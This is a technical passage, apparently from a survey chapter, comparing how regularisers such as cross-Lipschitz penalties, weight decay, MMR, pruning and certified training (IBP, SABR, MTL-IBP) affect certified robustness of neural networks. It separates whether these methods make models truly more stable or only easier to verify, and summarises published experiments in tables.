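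Regression differs from classification because it has no margin that shrinks with the weights. If a user tolerates an output change of τ, a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a certified radius of at least $\tau / L$, so halving the weights of a linear model doubles that radius. Strong weight decay can make a surrogate model (a regression network that replaces a slow simulation) look very stable by flattening its output, so its certified stability means little without its prediction error.

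### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko presented their guarantees for individual inputs as the first of their kind, and used them straight away to compare regularisers. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty acts on the slopes that appear in their theorem, those of the leads $f_c - f_j$. It averages the squared size of these slopes over all $K^2$ pairs of classes and all $n$ training inputs:

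$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{c,\,j} \big\|\nabla (f_c - f_j)(x_k)\big\|_2^2.$$

The Jacobian penalty also acts on slopes, but it includes the slopes that the scores share. In the two-pixel model, Ω is 12.5 and the sum of the squared Jacobian entries is 61. Adding $10x_1$ to both scores changes no lead and no prediction. Ω stays at 12.5, but the Jacobian sum rises to 441. The cross-Lipschitz penalty therefore does not penalise changes common to all the scores, which do not harm stability.

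Halving the weights of a linear model divides both penalties by four without changing the radius, so neither penalty measures stability on its own. During training, however, the cross-entropy loss pushes the leads up while the penalty pushes their slopes down. Together they favour a large ratio of lead to slope at the training points, which is roughly what the theorem certifies.

Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either dropout, weight decay, the cross-Lipschitz penalty or no regulariser. They trained each version on the original images, on randomly rotated and cropped images, and with adversarial training, which replaced half of each batch with attacked images. For each network, they computed the average guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius on the test images and the average size of the changes an attack needed to succeed.

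On MNIST, networks trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty had larger robustness guarantees than those trained with weight decay or dropout, and the attack needed larger input changes to change their predictions. Their test error was similar or lower. Hein and Andriushchenko were surprised that rotating and cropping the images did not make the networks more robust. Adversarial training increased both the guarantees and the size of the changes the attack needed.

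On CIFAR-10 with rotated and cropped images, the cross-Lipschitz networks had good test error and resisted the attack well, but their guarantees were not significantly better. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that a network with one hidden layer is too simple for these images. On German traffic signs, weight decay and the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave slightly larger guarantees than dropout. Dropout had a much lower test error there, and the attack needed changes of about the same size as with the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

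The cross-Lipschitz penalty clearly came first on only one of the three data sets. Hein and Andriushchenko plot the guarantees but do not tabulate them, so it is hard to say how large the penalty's advantage on MNIST was. They do give the size of the successful attack for some single images. For one handwritten 1, it was 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The altered digit still looked like a 1 with weight decay and dropout. With the penalty, it looked like a cross between a 1 and an 8, so the new prediction, 8, was defensible.

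They also tried the penalty on a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. The attack needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but test accuracy was slightly worse and training took ten times as long. They could not compute guarantees for so deep a network, so this comparison does not include certified radii.

### How a global bound changes the comparison

The theorem uses the steepest slope near each input. A cheaper version replaces it with one global bound for each pair of classes, calculated from the weights alone:

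$$\|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_2 \;\le\; \|w_c - w_j\|_2 \; \sigma_{\max}(U) \quad \text{for every input } y,$$

where $U$ holds the weights of the hidden layer and $w_c$ the weights from that layer to the score of class $c$. Hein and Andriushchenko computed both guarantees for the same networks. This is the global guarantee as a fraction of the local one, averaged over the test images:

| Regulariser | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
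|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

If two MNIST networks both had a local guarantee of 1.0, the global bound would certify about 0.68 for a network trained with weight decay and 0.21 for one trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The cross-Lipschitz network would need a local guarantee more than three times as large to match the weight-decay network's global guarantee. On CIFAR-10, it would need one about 1.4 times as large. Dropout networks would also need larger local guarantees than weight-decay networks, by a factor of 1.4 on MNIST and 1.8 on CIFAR-10.

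This is probably because the cross-Lipschitz penalty flattens the leads only around the training images. They can stay steep elsewhere, and a global bound has to cover the steepest place. Khromov and Singh saw something similar when they penalised the largest slope that a small network had at any training input. The test loss improved, but the product of the layer norms hardly changed. Certifying such a network with that product would therefore make the penalty look almost ineffective.

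### Weight decay at four strengths

In the experiments of Hein and Andriushchenko, weight decay serves mainly as a baseline. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, varied its strength λ directly. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and used IBP to test each image at $\varepsilon = 1$ in the $\ell_2$ norm:

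| λ | Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102.6 | 96.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.0001 | 100.9 | 96.4% | 59.4% |
| 0.001 | 87.0 | 96.2% | 67.5% |
| 0.01 | 40.1 | 94.0% | 84.1% |

The strongest weight decay raised certified accuracy by almost 26 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5. At λ = 0.001, certified accuracy rose by 9 points and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.3, which is arguably a better trade. The share of correctly classified images that IBP certified rose from 60% without weight decay to 89% at the strongest setting, so the effect isn't just due to which images the networks got right.

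Abuduweili and Liu explain this by noting that weight decay shrinks the product of the layers' norms, which bounds the Lipschitz constant. But the certified radius also depends on the margin, as the example with halved weights showed. The table does not report the margin, which Abuduweili and Liu list as a limitation.

Their other experiments suggest that the Lipschitz constant is not the whole explanation. They also varied the number of layers and the spread of the initial weights, α. All of these networks are 128 neurons wide:

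| Layers | α | Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 76.0 | 94.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 89.5 | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 102.5 | 96.5% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 92.8% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 819.6 | 97.4% | 0% |

The weight-decay figures appear to come from the four-layer network, since the row for λ = 0 almost matches it. At λ = 0.001, that network has a Lipschitz constant of 87.0 and a certified accuracy of 67.5%. The three-layer network without weight decay has a slightly larger Lipschitz constant but a certified accuracy of 80.6%. The two-layer network's certified accuracy is higher still. It exceeds even that of the four-layer network with the strongest weight decay, although the two-layer network's Lipschitz constant is nearly twice as large. Those two networks have almost the same ordinary accuracy.

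The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) usually get looser with each layer, which may well explain why the shallow networks score so high. Smaller initial weights also raised certified accuracy, by 14 points, but lowered the Lipschitz constant by only 3%. These experiments used only IBP as a verifier, so it is unclear how much of the gain from weight decay comes from the network being more stable and how much from it being easier for IBP to bound tightly.

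The table also gives only one figure for each strength, with no spread over training seeds, so the small rise from 58.3% to 59.4% could be due to chance. The later steps are much larger, and every step is in the same direction, so the overall trend is probably real for this network and verifier.

Training time could produce a similar trend. Abuduweili and Liu found that the Lipschitz constant rose throughout training, while certified accuracy rose early on and then declined. Khromov and Singh found that the largest slope at the training inputs of a small network grew by a factor of 63 from the start to the end of training. They also found larger values with the Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent. A regulariser that makes a network fit the data more slowly may therefore have a similar effect to stopping training earlier. To distinguish the two, a comparison would need to include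 a network whose training was simply stopped earlier, at the same accuracy.

### Enlarging the linear regions

A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so it divides the input space into regions with constant slopes. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, built a regulariser on this fact. For each input they compute two distances. One is the distance to the edge of the region, where the first neuron switches:

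$$d_B(x) = \min_{k} \frac{|z_k(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x)\|_q},$$

where $z_k$ is the incoming value of neuron $k$. The other is the distance at which the predicted class would change if the slopes at $x$ held everywhere:

$$d_D(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

If $d_D$ is smaller than $d_B$, the linear calculation is valid up to the decision boundary, and $d_D$ is exactly the critical ε. If $d_B$ is smaller, the calculation is valid only up to $d_B$, which is then a certified radius.

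Model B from the earlier examples, whose lead is $1.2 - 0.6\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, shows both cases. Its neuron switches at $x = 0$ and its prediction changes at $x = 2$. At $x = 1.5$, the distances to these points are $d_B = 1.5$ and $d_D = 0.5$, so the critical ε is 0.5. At $x = 0.4$, the distances are $d_B = 0.4$ and $d_D = 1.6$, so this method certifies only 0.4, although the critical ε is 1.6.

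In networks with ordinary training the regions are tiny, and these certificates are worth little. The maximum margin regulariser (MMR) enlarges both distances during training:

$$\text{MMR}(x) = \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here $\bar d_D$ is calculated for the true class and is negative when the network misclassifies $x$. Each term becomes zero once its distance reaches the target γ. In practice, Croce and colleagues average each term over several of the nearest boundaries, so that each training step moves more boundaries.

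On German traffic signs, the method found the exact critical ε for 12,596 of 12,630 test images for a network with one hidden layer, compared with about 1% of images when the network was trained in the ordinary way.

Croce and colleagues usually obtained the best results with MMR targets of 1.5 to 2 times the ε at which they later tested the network. Weight decay and dropout have no comparable target, so part of MMR's strength at the tested ε may come from choosing its target to suit that ε.

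### Which penalty leads to the most certificates?

Croce and colleagues also certified networks trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, using a linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter instead of the original theorem. This removes one worry about the earlier comparison, in which the penalty and the certificate were made for each other. The table shows networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, tested at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in the $\ell_2$ norm:

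| Training | Accuracy | Survive attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 90.3% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.6% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| MMR | 97.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| MMR and adversarial training | 98.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| Certified training | 98.8% | 97.6% | 94.8% |

The share of images that are truly stable and correctly classified lies between the values in the last two columns. It is at most 90.3% for ordinary training and at least 92.8% for the cross-Lipschitz penalty, so the cross-Lipschitz network is more stable at this ε whether or not the undecided images are stable. The same argument holds for MMR, though the gap between the bounds is less than one percentage point. This is stronger evidence than a higher certified accuracy alone, but each row describes only one trained network, and the cross-Lipschitz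 network was the one with the highest certified accuracy out of several.

The order among the robust methods is less certain. The cross-Lipschitz penalty has higher certified accuracy than adversarial training, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. Certified training has the highest certified accuracy, but Croce and colleagues point out that it directly optimises the relaxation they used for the test.

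With the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ranking of the methods depended on the architecture. For the network with one hidden layer, certified accuracy was 89.1% with certified training, 85.9% with MMR and adversarial training combined, and 75.1% with MMR alone. For a small convolutional network, MMR combined with adversarial training had the highest certified accuracy, at 96.4%, and certified training reached 95.6%.

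On CIFAR-10, MMR raised certified accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ from zero to 39%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 75% to 65%. The MNIST results gave no reason to expect so large a loss.

To find out which part of MMR matters, Croce and colleagues removed the first term and penalised only the distance to the decision boundary. These are the average $\ell_2$ distances on 1,000 test images:

| Network | Penalty | Test error | Proved radius | Adversarial change |
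|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | Both terms | 1.51% | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| | Decision boundary only | 0.93% | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | Both terms | 12.82% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | Decision boundary only | 12.41% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | Both terms | 10.22% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| | Decision boundary only | 9.83% | 0.31 | 1.30 |

The penalty on region edges, which keeps neurons from switching near the data, raised the proved radius in every case. On MNIST the radius doubled while the adversarial changes stayed the same size. On Fashion-MNIST it rose by 60%, but the adversarial changes became a third smaller. The penalty clearly helps the verifier, but its effect on the model's actual stability seems to vary.

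MMR also made networks faster to check. A MIP solver with a limit of two minutes per image took almost 2,000 minutes to check 1,000 MNIST images on an ordinary convolutional network, so it must have run out of time on nearly all of them. With MMR at various strengths, the check took between 35 and 79 minutes, and at least 99.3% of the images received a certificate. Increasing the strength helped at first, but at the highest strength the network became less robust and took longer to check.

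These results make the certified accuracies that Abuduweili and Liu report look surprisingly high. They certified 58% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 on a four-layer network without weight decay. Croce and colleagues measured an average proved radius of only 0.34 on an ordinary MNIST network with one hidden layer, and an average adversarial change of 0.98. Different pixel scales could account for part of the discrepancy, but Abuduweili and Liu do not state theirs. If they divided the pixel values by 0.3081, as Hoffman and colleagues did, a distance of 1 would correspond to 0.31 on the usual scale. Correcting for this would shrink the certified radius but leave the trend across the four strengths of weight decay unchanged.

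### Jacobian penalties

The Jacobian penalty is easier to use on deep networks than the cross-Lipschitz penalty or MMR, mainly because it is cheap. The exact penalty needs one extra backward pass through the network for each class, which would mean 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it from a single pass instead. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per class, and use the identity

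$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = K \; \mathbb{E}_v \, \|v^\top J(x)\|_2^2.$$

The product $v^\top J(x)$ is the gradient of a single number, $v \cdot f(x)$, so one backward pass computes it. The estimate is noisy for a single image, but much of the noise averages out over a batch of 100. The resulting networks were nearly identical to those trained with the exact penalty, and training on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as training without a penalty.

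On MNIST, the average Jacobian was about a quarter as large with the Jacobian penalty as with weight decay. If the two networks had equal margins, a first estimate of the distance to the boundary would be about four times as large with the Jacobian penalty, but this advantage would vanish if the penalty also made the margins four times smaller. Hoffman and colleagues do not report the margins, so we cannot tell from the Jacobian sizes alone which network is more stable.

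They do report how the networks performed on altered images. The Jacobian penalty gave the best accuracy under random noise. Against gradient attacks, adding it to weight decay and dropout helped more than adding adversarial training did. However, the adversarial training was mild. It used single-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, while one test attack could change pixels by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

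The advantage did not carry over to a different data set. Hoffman and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Weight decay had the highest accuracy (83.3%), followed by dropout (81.9%), the Jacobian penalty (81.3%) and no regulariser (80.4%). Low sensitivity to small changes evidently does not guarantee good performance on digits that differ in other ways.

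None of these tests involved a certificate. The cross-Lipschitz results suggest that a Jacobian penalty would raise certified accuracy too, since both penalties lower the slopes at the training points. The size of the gain presumably depends on the verifier, and a bound based on the product of layer norms might reflect almost none of it.

### Dropout

The evidence on dropout is the thinnest. In Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST experiments, dropout shrank the Jacobian far less than weight decay did, though they tried only one setting of each.

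Khromov and Singh separately varied dropout and weight decay in a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They measured the largest slope at any training image, using the spectral norm of the Jacobian. This slope fell as either regulariser became stronger, though the trend for weight decay was somewhat noisy.

This largest slope is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper somewhere between the training images. It therefore cannot certify anything, since dividing a margin by too small a slope gives too large a radius. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is still close to the true value on the inputs that matter. In a test with only two input dimensions, they could check this by sampling a million points. The largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 over the whole sample, while the product of layer norms was 389.

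For large networks, the product is useless as a certificate. Khromov and Singh found that in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Even if a regulariser cut it by a factor of a million, the certified radius would still be effectively zero.

Among the certified experiments described above, only those of Hein and Andriushchenko include dropout, and their certified networks have a single hidden layer. *DREG*, the comparison with 960 runs, tested dropout in 2026 on a wider range of data, but it used corrupted inputs and no certificates. These experiments don't show whether dropout makes a deep network easier or harder to certify than weight decay does.

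## Does a higher certificate mean a more stable model or one that is easier to verify?

The certified radius $r$ at an input can never exceed the critical ε, written here as $\varepsilon^*$. The radius is therefore a product,

$$r = t\,\varepsilon^*, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the critical ε that the verifier can prove. A regulariser can increase $r$ by making the model more stable, which raises $\varepsilon^*$, or by making it easier to verify, which raises $t$. Suppose that a network trained with weight decay has a critical ε of 0.10, of which the verifier proves 30%. A network trained with another penalty has a critical ε of 0.08, of which the verifier proves 75%. The certified radii are 0.03 and 0.06, so the other penalty doubles the certified radius although its network is 20% less stable.

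Certified accuracy at a fixed ε also rises if fragile inputs become stable or if the verifier can now certify inputs that were already stable. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between a network's true bound and the tightness of the verifier's estimate.

Tightness is useful in practice because a user who needs a guarantee cannot rely on stability that nobody can prove. But it is not evidence that a regulariser makes models more stable. Several penalties are designed to raise $t$, and ordinary ones may raise it as a side effect.

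### Penalties on unstable neurons

Linear relaxation introduces error only at unstable neurons. For a neuron with limits $l < 0 < u$, the error of the upper line is largest at $z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has the height

$$\frac{-l\,u}{u - l}.$$

When a ReLU neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, the largest gap between the ReLU and its tightest linear upper bound is 0.5. If the range has the same width but runs from −0.2 to 1.8, the largest gap is 0.18. For a stable neuron, whose input range does not cross zero, there is no gap. Unstable neurons also multiply the cases that a complete verifier may have to check.

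Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, turned this into a regulariser, the ReLU-stability loss. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, writes it as an average over the $n$ hidden neurons:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} -\tanh(1 + l_k u_k).$$

If both limits have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. It is 0 for limits of −1 and 1, and almost 1 for limits of −2 and 2. Xiao and colleagues added this loss to adversarial training. They also used an L1 penalty and removed small weights, because sparse weights also make exact verification faster. According to Tsay, the loss reduced the number of unstable neurons and made MIP verification considerably faster.

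The tanh function is nearly flat for large inputs, so training gets almost no signal from the most unstable neurons. For example, a neuron with limits −5 and 5 has a penalty of almost exactly 1, and narrowing the range to −4 and 4 hardly changes it. This weak signal may be why the loss did poorly in two later comparisons.

One of these comparisons comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. Their own method needs no limits for the neurons. It searches the ball for a point $x'$ where as many neurons as possible switch, and penalises the switches:

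$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) - \beta \min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_k \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign} z_k(x) = \operatorname{sign} z_k(x')\big].$$

Here $z_k$ is the incoming value of neuron $k$, and β sets the strength. Gradient descent cannot use a count, so in practice the method replaces it with the cosine similarity between each layer's incoming values at $x$ and at $x'$. The method also penalises the difference between the network's outputs at the two points. This extra term encourages true stability, so the method can raise $\varepsilon^*$ as well as $t$.

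They trained MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with this method, with the ReLU-stability loss and with two standard forms of adversarial training, one of them called TRADES. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images for up to 120 seconds each. These are the results at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for their largest network, which has 1.9 million parameters:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Survive attack | Stable neurons |
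|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step attacks | 0.2% | 95.5% | 10.0% |
| TRADES | 2.3% | 96.1% | 17.2% |
| ReLU-stability loss | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.3% |
| Neuron consistency | 46.3% | 96.0% | 68.7% |

The four networks are almost equally hard to attack, but their certified accuracy ranges from 0.2% to 46.3%. The attack results give no sign that neuron consistency made the model more stable. The network trained with it had far fewer unstable neurons, which made it easier to verify. The ReLU-stability loss left the fewest stable neurons of all, although it was designed to increase their number.

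On a smaller network with 0.16 million parameters, stable neurons and a stable model came apart. Liu and colleagues combined multi-step adversarial training with their penalty, again testing at $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Survive attack | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step attacks | 86.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| With neuron consistency | 76.7% | 81.9% | 93.8% |

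At least 86.7% of images are stable and correctly classified without the penalty, compared with at most 81.9% with it. If the attack and the verifier ran on comparable test images, the penalty made the network less stable at this ε, even though it raised the share of stable neurons by 28 percentage points. Part of the drop comes from lower ordinary accuracy, which fell by 3.9 points.

The same combination on the largest network raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 83.4% and accuracy under attack by 0.4 points. The penalty therefore helped a great deal where the difficulty of verification was the main limit on certified accuracy, and did harm elsewhere.

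In a further test on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tuned the methods until their accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other. Neuron consistency then had the most robustness proofs at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. Its accuracy under attack was also generally higher, so some of its advantage in this test may come from the model being more stable.

### Penalties on the bounds

Tsay compares ordinary and verification-oriented penalties on regression networks that serve as surrogate models. A MIP solver finds each network's smallest output over a box of inputs. The experiment certifies no inputs, but the solver uses the same ReLU encoding as a complete verifier, so the results show which penalties make that encoding easier to handle.

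Besides L1, L2 (weight decay) and the ReLU-stability loss, the comparison includes three new penalties. The bound-width penalty is the average width of the neurons' IBP ranges:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (u_k - l_k).$$

The distance-to-stability penalty measures how far the nearer limit would have to move to make the neuron stable:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \min\big(\max(0, -l_k),\ \max(0, u_k)\big).$$

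Unlike the tanh loss, this penalty has the same slope however unstable the neuron is. A neuron with limits −5 and 1 contributes 1, and training pushes its upper limit down.

The relaxation-gap penalty acts on the error at the output. For a training input $x_i$, let $V(x_i)$ be the smallest output that the linear relaxation allows. The limits $l$ and $u$ come from the whole box, so the relaxation allows a range of outputs even when the input is a single point. The penalty is the average of

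$$f(x_i) - V(x_i).$$

Computing each gap requires solving a linear programme during training, so this penalty makes training roughly four to eleven times slower. The IBP-based penalties usually less than double the training time, although in one setting they tripled it.

These are results for the two-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. The networks have three hidden layers of 25 neurons, and each penalty has strength $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The last column gives the test error relative to a network without a penalty, averaged over three test functions:

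| Penalty | Unstable neurons (of 75) | Relaxation gap | Solve time | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 94.92 | 463 s | 1.00 |
| L1 | 74.8 | 17.13 | 116 s | 10.55 |
| L2 | 71.2 | 19.20 | 98 s | 3.71 |
| ReLU-stability loss | 74.9 | 87.16 | 272 s | 0.97 |
| Distance to stability | 64.5 | 11.36 | 9.3 s | 0.61 |
| Bound width | 62.5 | 9.36 | 5.0 s | 0.40 |
| Relaxation gap | 75.0 | 0.01 | 1.7 s | 0.65 |
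| Bound width and gap | 58.0 | 0.21 | 0.5 s | 0.47 |

The L1 and L2 penalties are sums over all weights, while the others are averages, so L1 and L2 regularise much harder at the same λ. It is fairer to compare the penalties at similar error. With $\lambda = 10^{-2}$, the bound-width penalty has a relative error of 4.8, close to the 3.7 of L2 in the table. It leaves 12 unstable neurons and a solve time of 0.01 seconds, against 71 neurons and 98 seconds for L2, so the difference in scale does not fully explain its advantage.

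L1 and L2 regularisation cut the relaxation gap by about four fifths, even though they left nearly every neuron unstable. This makes it more likely that tighter bounds explain part of the gain Abuduweili and Liu found from weight decay under IBP.

A network could lower the bound-width penalty without becoming any easier to verify. Halving the weights and biases of a hidden layer and doubling the weights that follow it doesn't change the function the network computes. The ranges in that layer become half as wide, but the same neurons are unstable and the error at the output is unchanged. In the experiment, the penalty clearly did more than rescale weights, because the number of unstable neurons and the gap both fell.

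### Pruning

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually the smallest ones. IBP multiplies the half-widths of the incoming ranges by $|W|$, so every weight set to zero narrows the ranges in the next layer. Li and colleagues tested several pruning methods on a seven-layer convolutional network. In the most common method, they trained the network, removed the smallest 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. After 16 rounds about 3% of the weights remained.

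They also adapted the ReLU-stability loss to networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel by a learned factor γ:

$$-\tanh\!\left(1 + \frac{l_k u_k}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

Dividing by $\gamma^2$ removes the effect of the rescaling on the limits. The penalty is then largest for unstable neurons in channels with a small $\gamma$, which the method treats as less important.

These are results for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ after adversarial training. The verifier was β-CROWN, with 300 seconds per image:

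| Network | Accuracy | Survive attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Smallest weights removed | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| Same, with adapted stability loss | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Whole channels removed | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |

Certified accuracy rises by more than 20 points, while accuracy under attack falls by 13 to 19. The network with whole channels removed has the highest certified accuracy but the lowest accuracy under attack. Its mean verification time falls from 279 to 73 seconds per image. Nearly all of the gain in certified accuracy looks like an improvement in tightness, accompanied by a loss of accuracy and probably of true stability.

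Pruning had a different effect on networks with certified training. Removing small weights and adding the adapted loss raised certified accuracy from 43.0% to 51.2% and ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 62.2%. The share of correctly classified images that received a certificate rose only from 79% to 82%, so most of the gain in certified accuracy came from classifying more images correctly.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Li and colleagues verified every pruned version and reported the one with the highest certified accuracy, which biases the comparison towards pruning because there was only one unpruned network. They used 200 test images, so one percentage point is two images. They also ran the adversarial-training experiments only once.

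### Certified training

Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. With the lower bounds $\underline{m}_j(\varepsilon)$ on the lead of the true class $y$ over each rival $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\!\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j(\varepsilon)}\Big),$$

if IBP supplies the bounds. The loss falls when the model becomes more stable, and also when the IBP bounds become tighter, so training improves $\varepsilon^*$ and $t$ together.

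*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) splits each bound into the lead at the centre of the ball and the half-width of the range that IBP computes for that lead. The centre term rewards accuracy, and the half-width acts as the regulariser. The half-width can be very large because most linear and convolutional layers in the paper's networks widened the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. Limiting it reduces accuracy.

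Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), makes the strength of this regulariser adjustable. It runs an attack to find a high-loss point in the ball, places a small box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around that point, shifts the box if needed to keep it inside the ball, and applies IBP only to the box. When λ = 1, the box is the whole ball and SABR is ordinary IBP training, while as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

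Shrinking the box reduces the half-width more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove this for a ReLU layer whose incoming values are more often negative than positive, as they are in trained networks. A small box leaves most of those neurons off, so they contribute no width, while a large box switches many of them on. The loss over the small box is no longer a bound for the whole ball, so a verifier has to certify the finished network.

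They trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and certified the first 1,000 test images in three ways. One was IBP, another was DeepPoly, a linear relaxation, and the last was MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose as λ fell. Certified accuracy depended on the verifier:

- With λ = 1, the three verifiers gave nearly the same result.
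- As λ fell, certified accuracy under IBP dropped quickly, although the training itself used IBP.
- Under DeepPoly it dropped more slowly, but it never rose.
- Under MN-BaB it rose at first, and fell only when λ became very small.

An experimenter who used only IBP would conclude that the strongest regularisation is best. One who used MN-BaB would choose a weaker setting and get a more accurate network with more certificates. The ranking therefore depends on the verifier in real networks too, as it did in the earlier two-model example. The pattern held at both tested values of ε and was stronger in narrower networks.

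On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, IBP bounds classified 1.2% of neurons as unstable in networks trained with IBP, 3.7% in those trained with SABR and 65.5% in those trained adversarially. SABR therefore kept most of IBP's advantage in ease of verification. It also conflicted less with accuracy, as the gradient of its training loss had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with that of the ordinary loss (at λ = 0.05), compared with 0.56 for IBP.

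Other methods weaken the regulariser in different ways. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss:

$$(1 - \tau)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \tau\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same with SABR's small box. CROWN-IBP instead tightens the output bounds with linear relaxation.

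### Published rankings under one verifier

The papers that introduced these methods often copied the results of earlier methods, even though verifiers, time limits and tuning differed. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, implemented them all in one library with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture and certified every network with MN-BaB. They corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and increased an L1 penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched. These are certified accuracies in per cent, as published and as retuned:

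| Training | MNIST 0.3, published | Retuned | CIFAR-10 2/255, published | Retuned | CIFAR-10 8/255, published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.10 | 93.80 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 34.97 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 92.98 | 93.90 | 53.97 | 57.11 | 33.38 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 93.40 | 93.68 | 62.84 | 63.61 | 35.13 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 93.62 | 93.95 | 61.56 | 61.27 | 35.10 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 93.51 | 93.64 | 62.98 | 64.21 | 34.65 | 35.11 |
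| MTL-IBP | 93.62 | 93.90 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 35.44 | 35.41 |

On MNIST, CROWN-IBP moves from last place to a tie for second, and plain IBP overtakes SABR and STAPS. The best method's lead over IBP shrinks from 0.52 points to 0.15, or 15 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead shrinks from 0.47 points to 0.13. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, CROWN-IBP rises from 17.9% to 22.1% and passes SABR and TAPS, whose published figures were higher.

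At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 the order of the methods doesn't change, and MTL-IBP still leads IBP by 8.4 points, down from 10.4. This large difference remained when all the methods were treated the same way, but most of the small ones did not. The retuning changed several things at once, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the verifier, the L1 penalty and the corrected code on each improvement.

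The methods also tend to fail on the same images. For the MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Mao and colleagues found that all six methods led to a certificate on 9,180 images and none did on 452, so the methods differed on only the remaining 368.

### How much regularisation is best?

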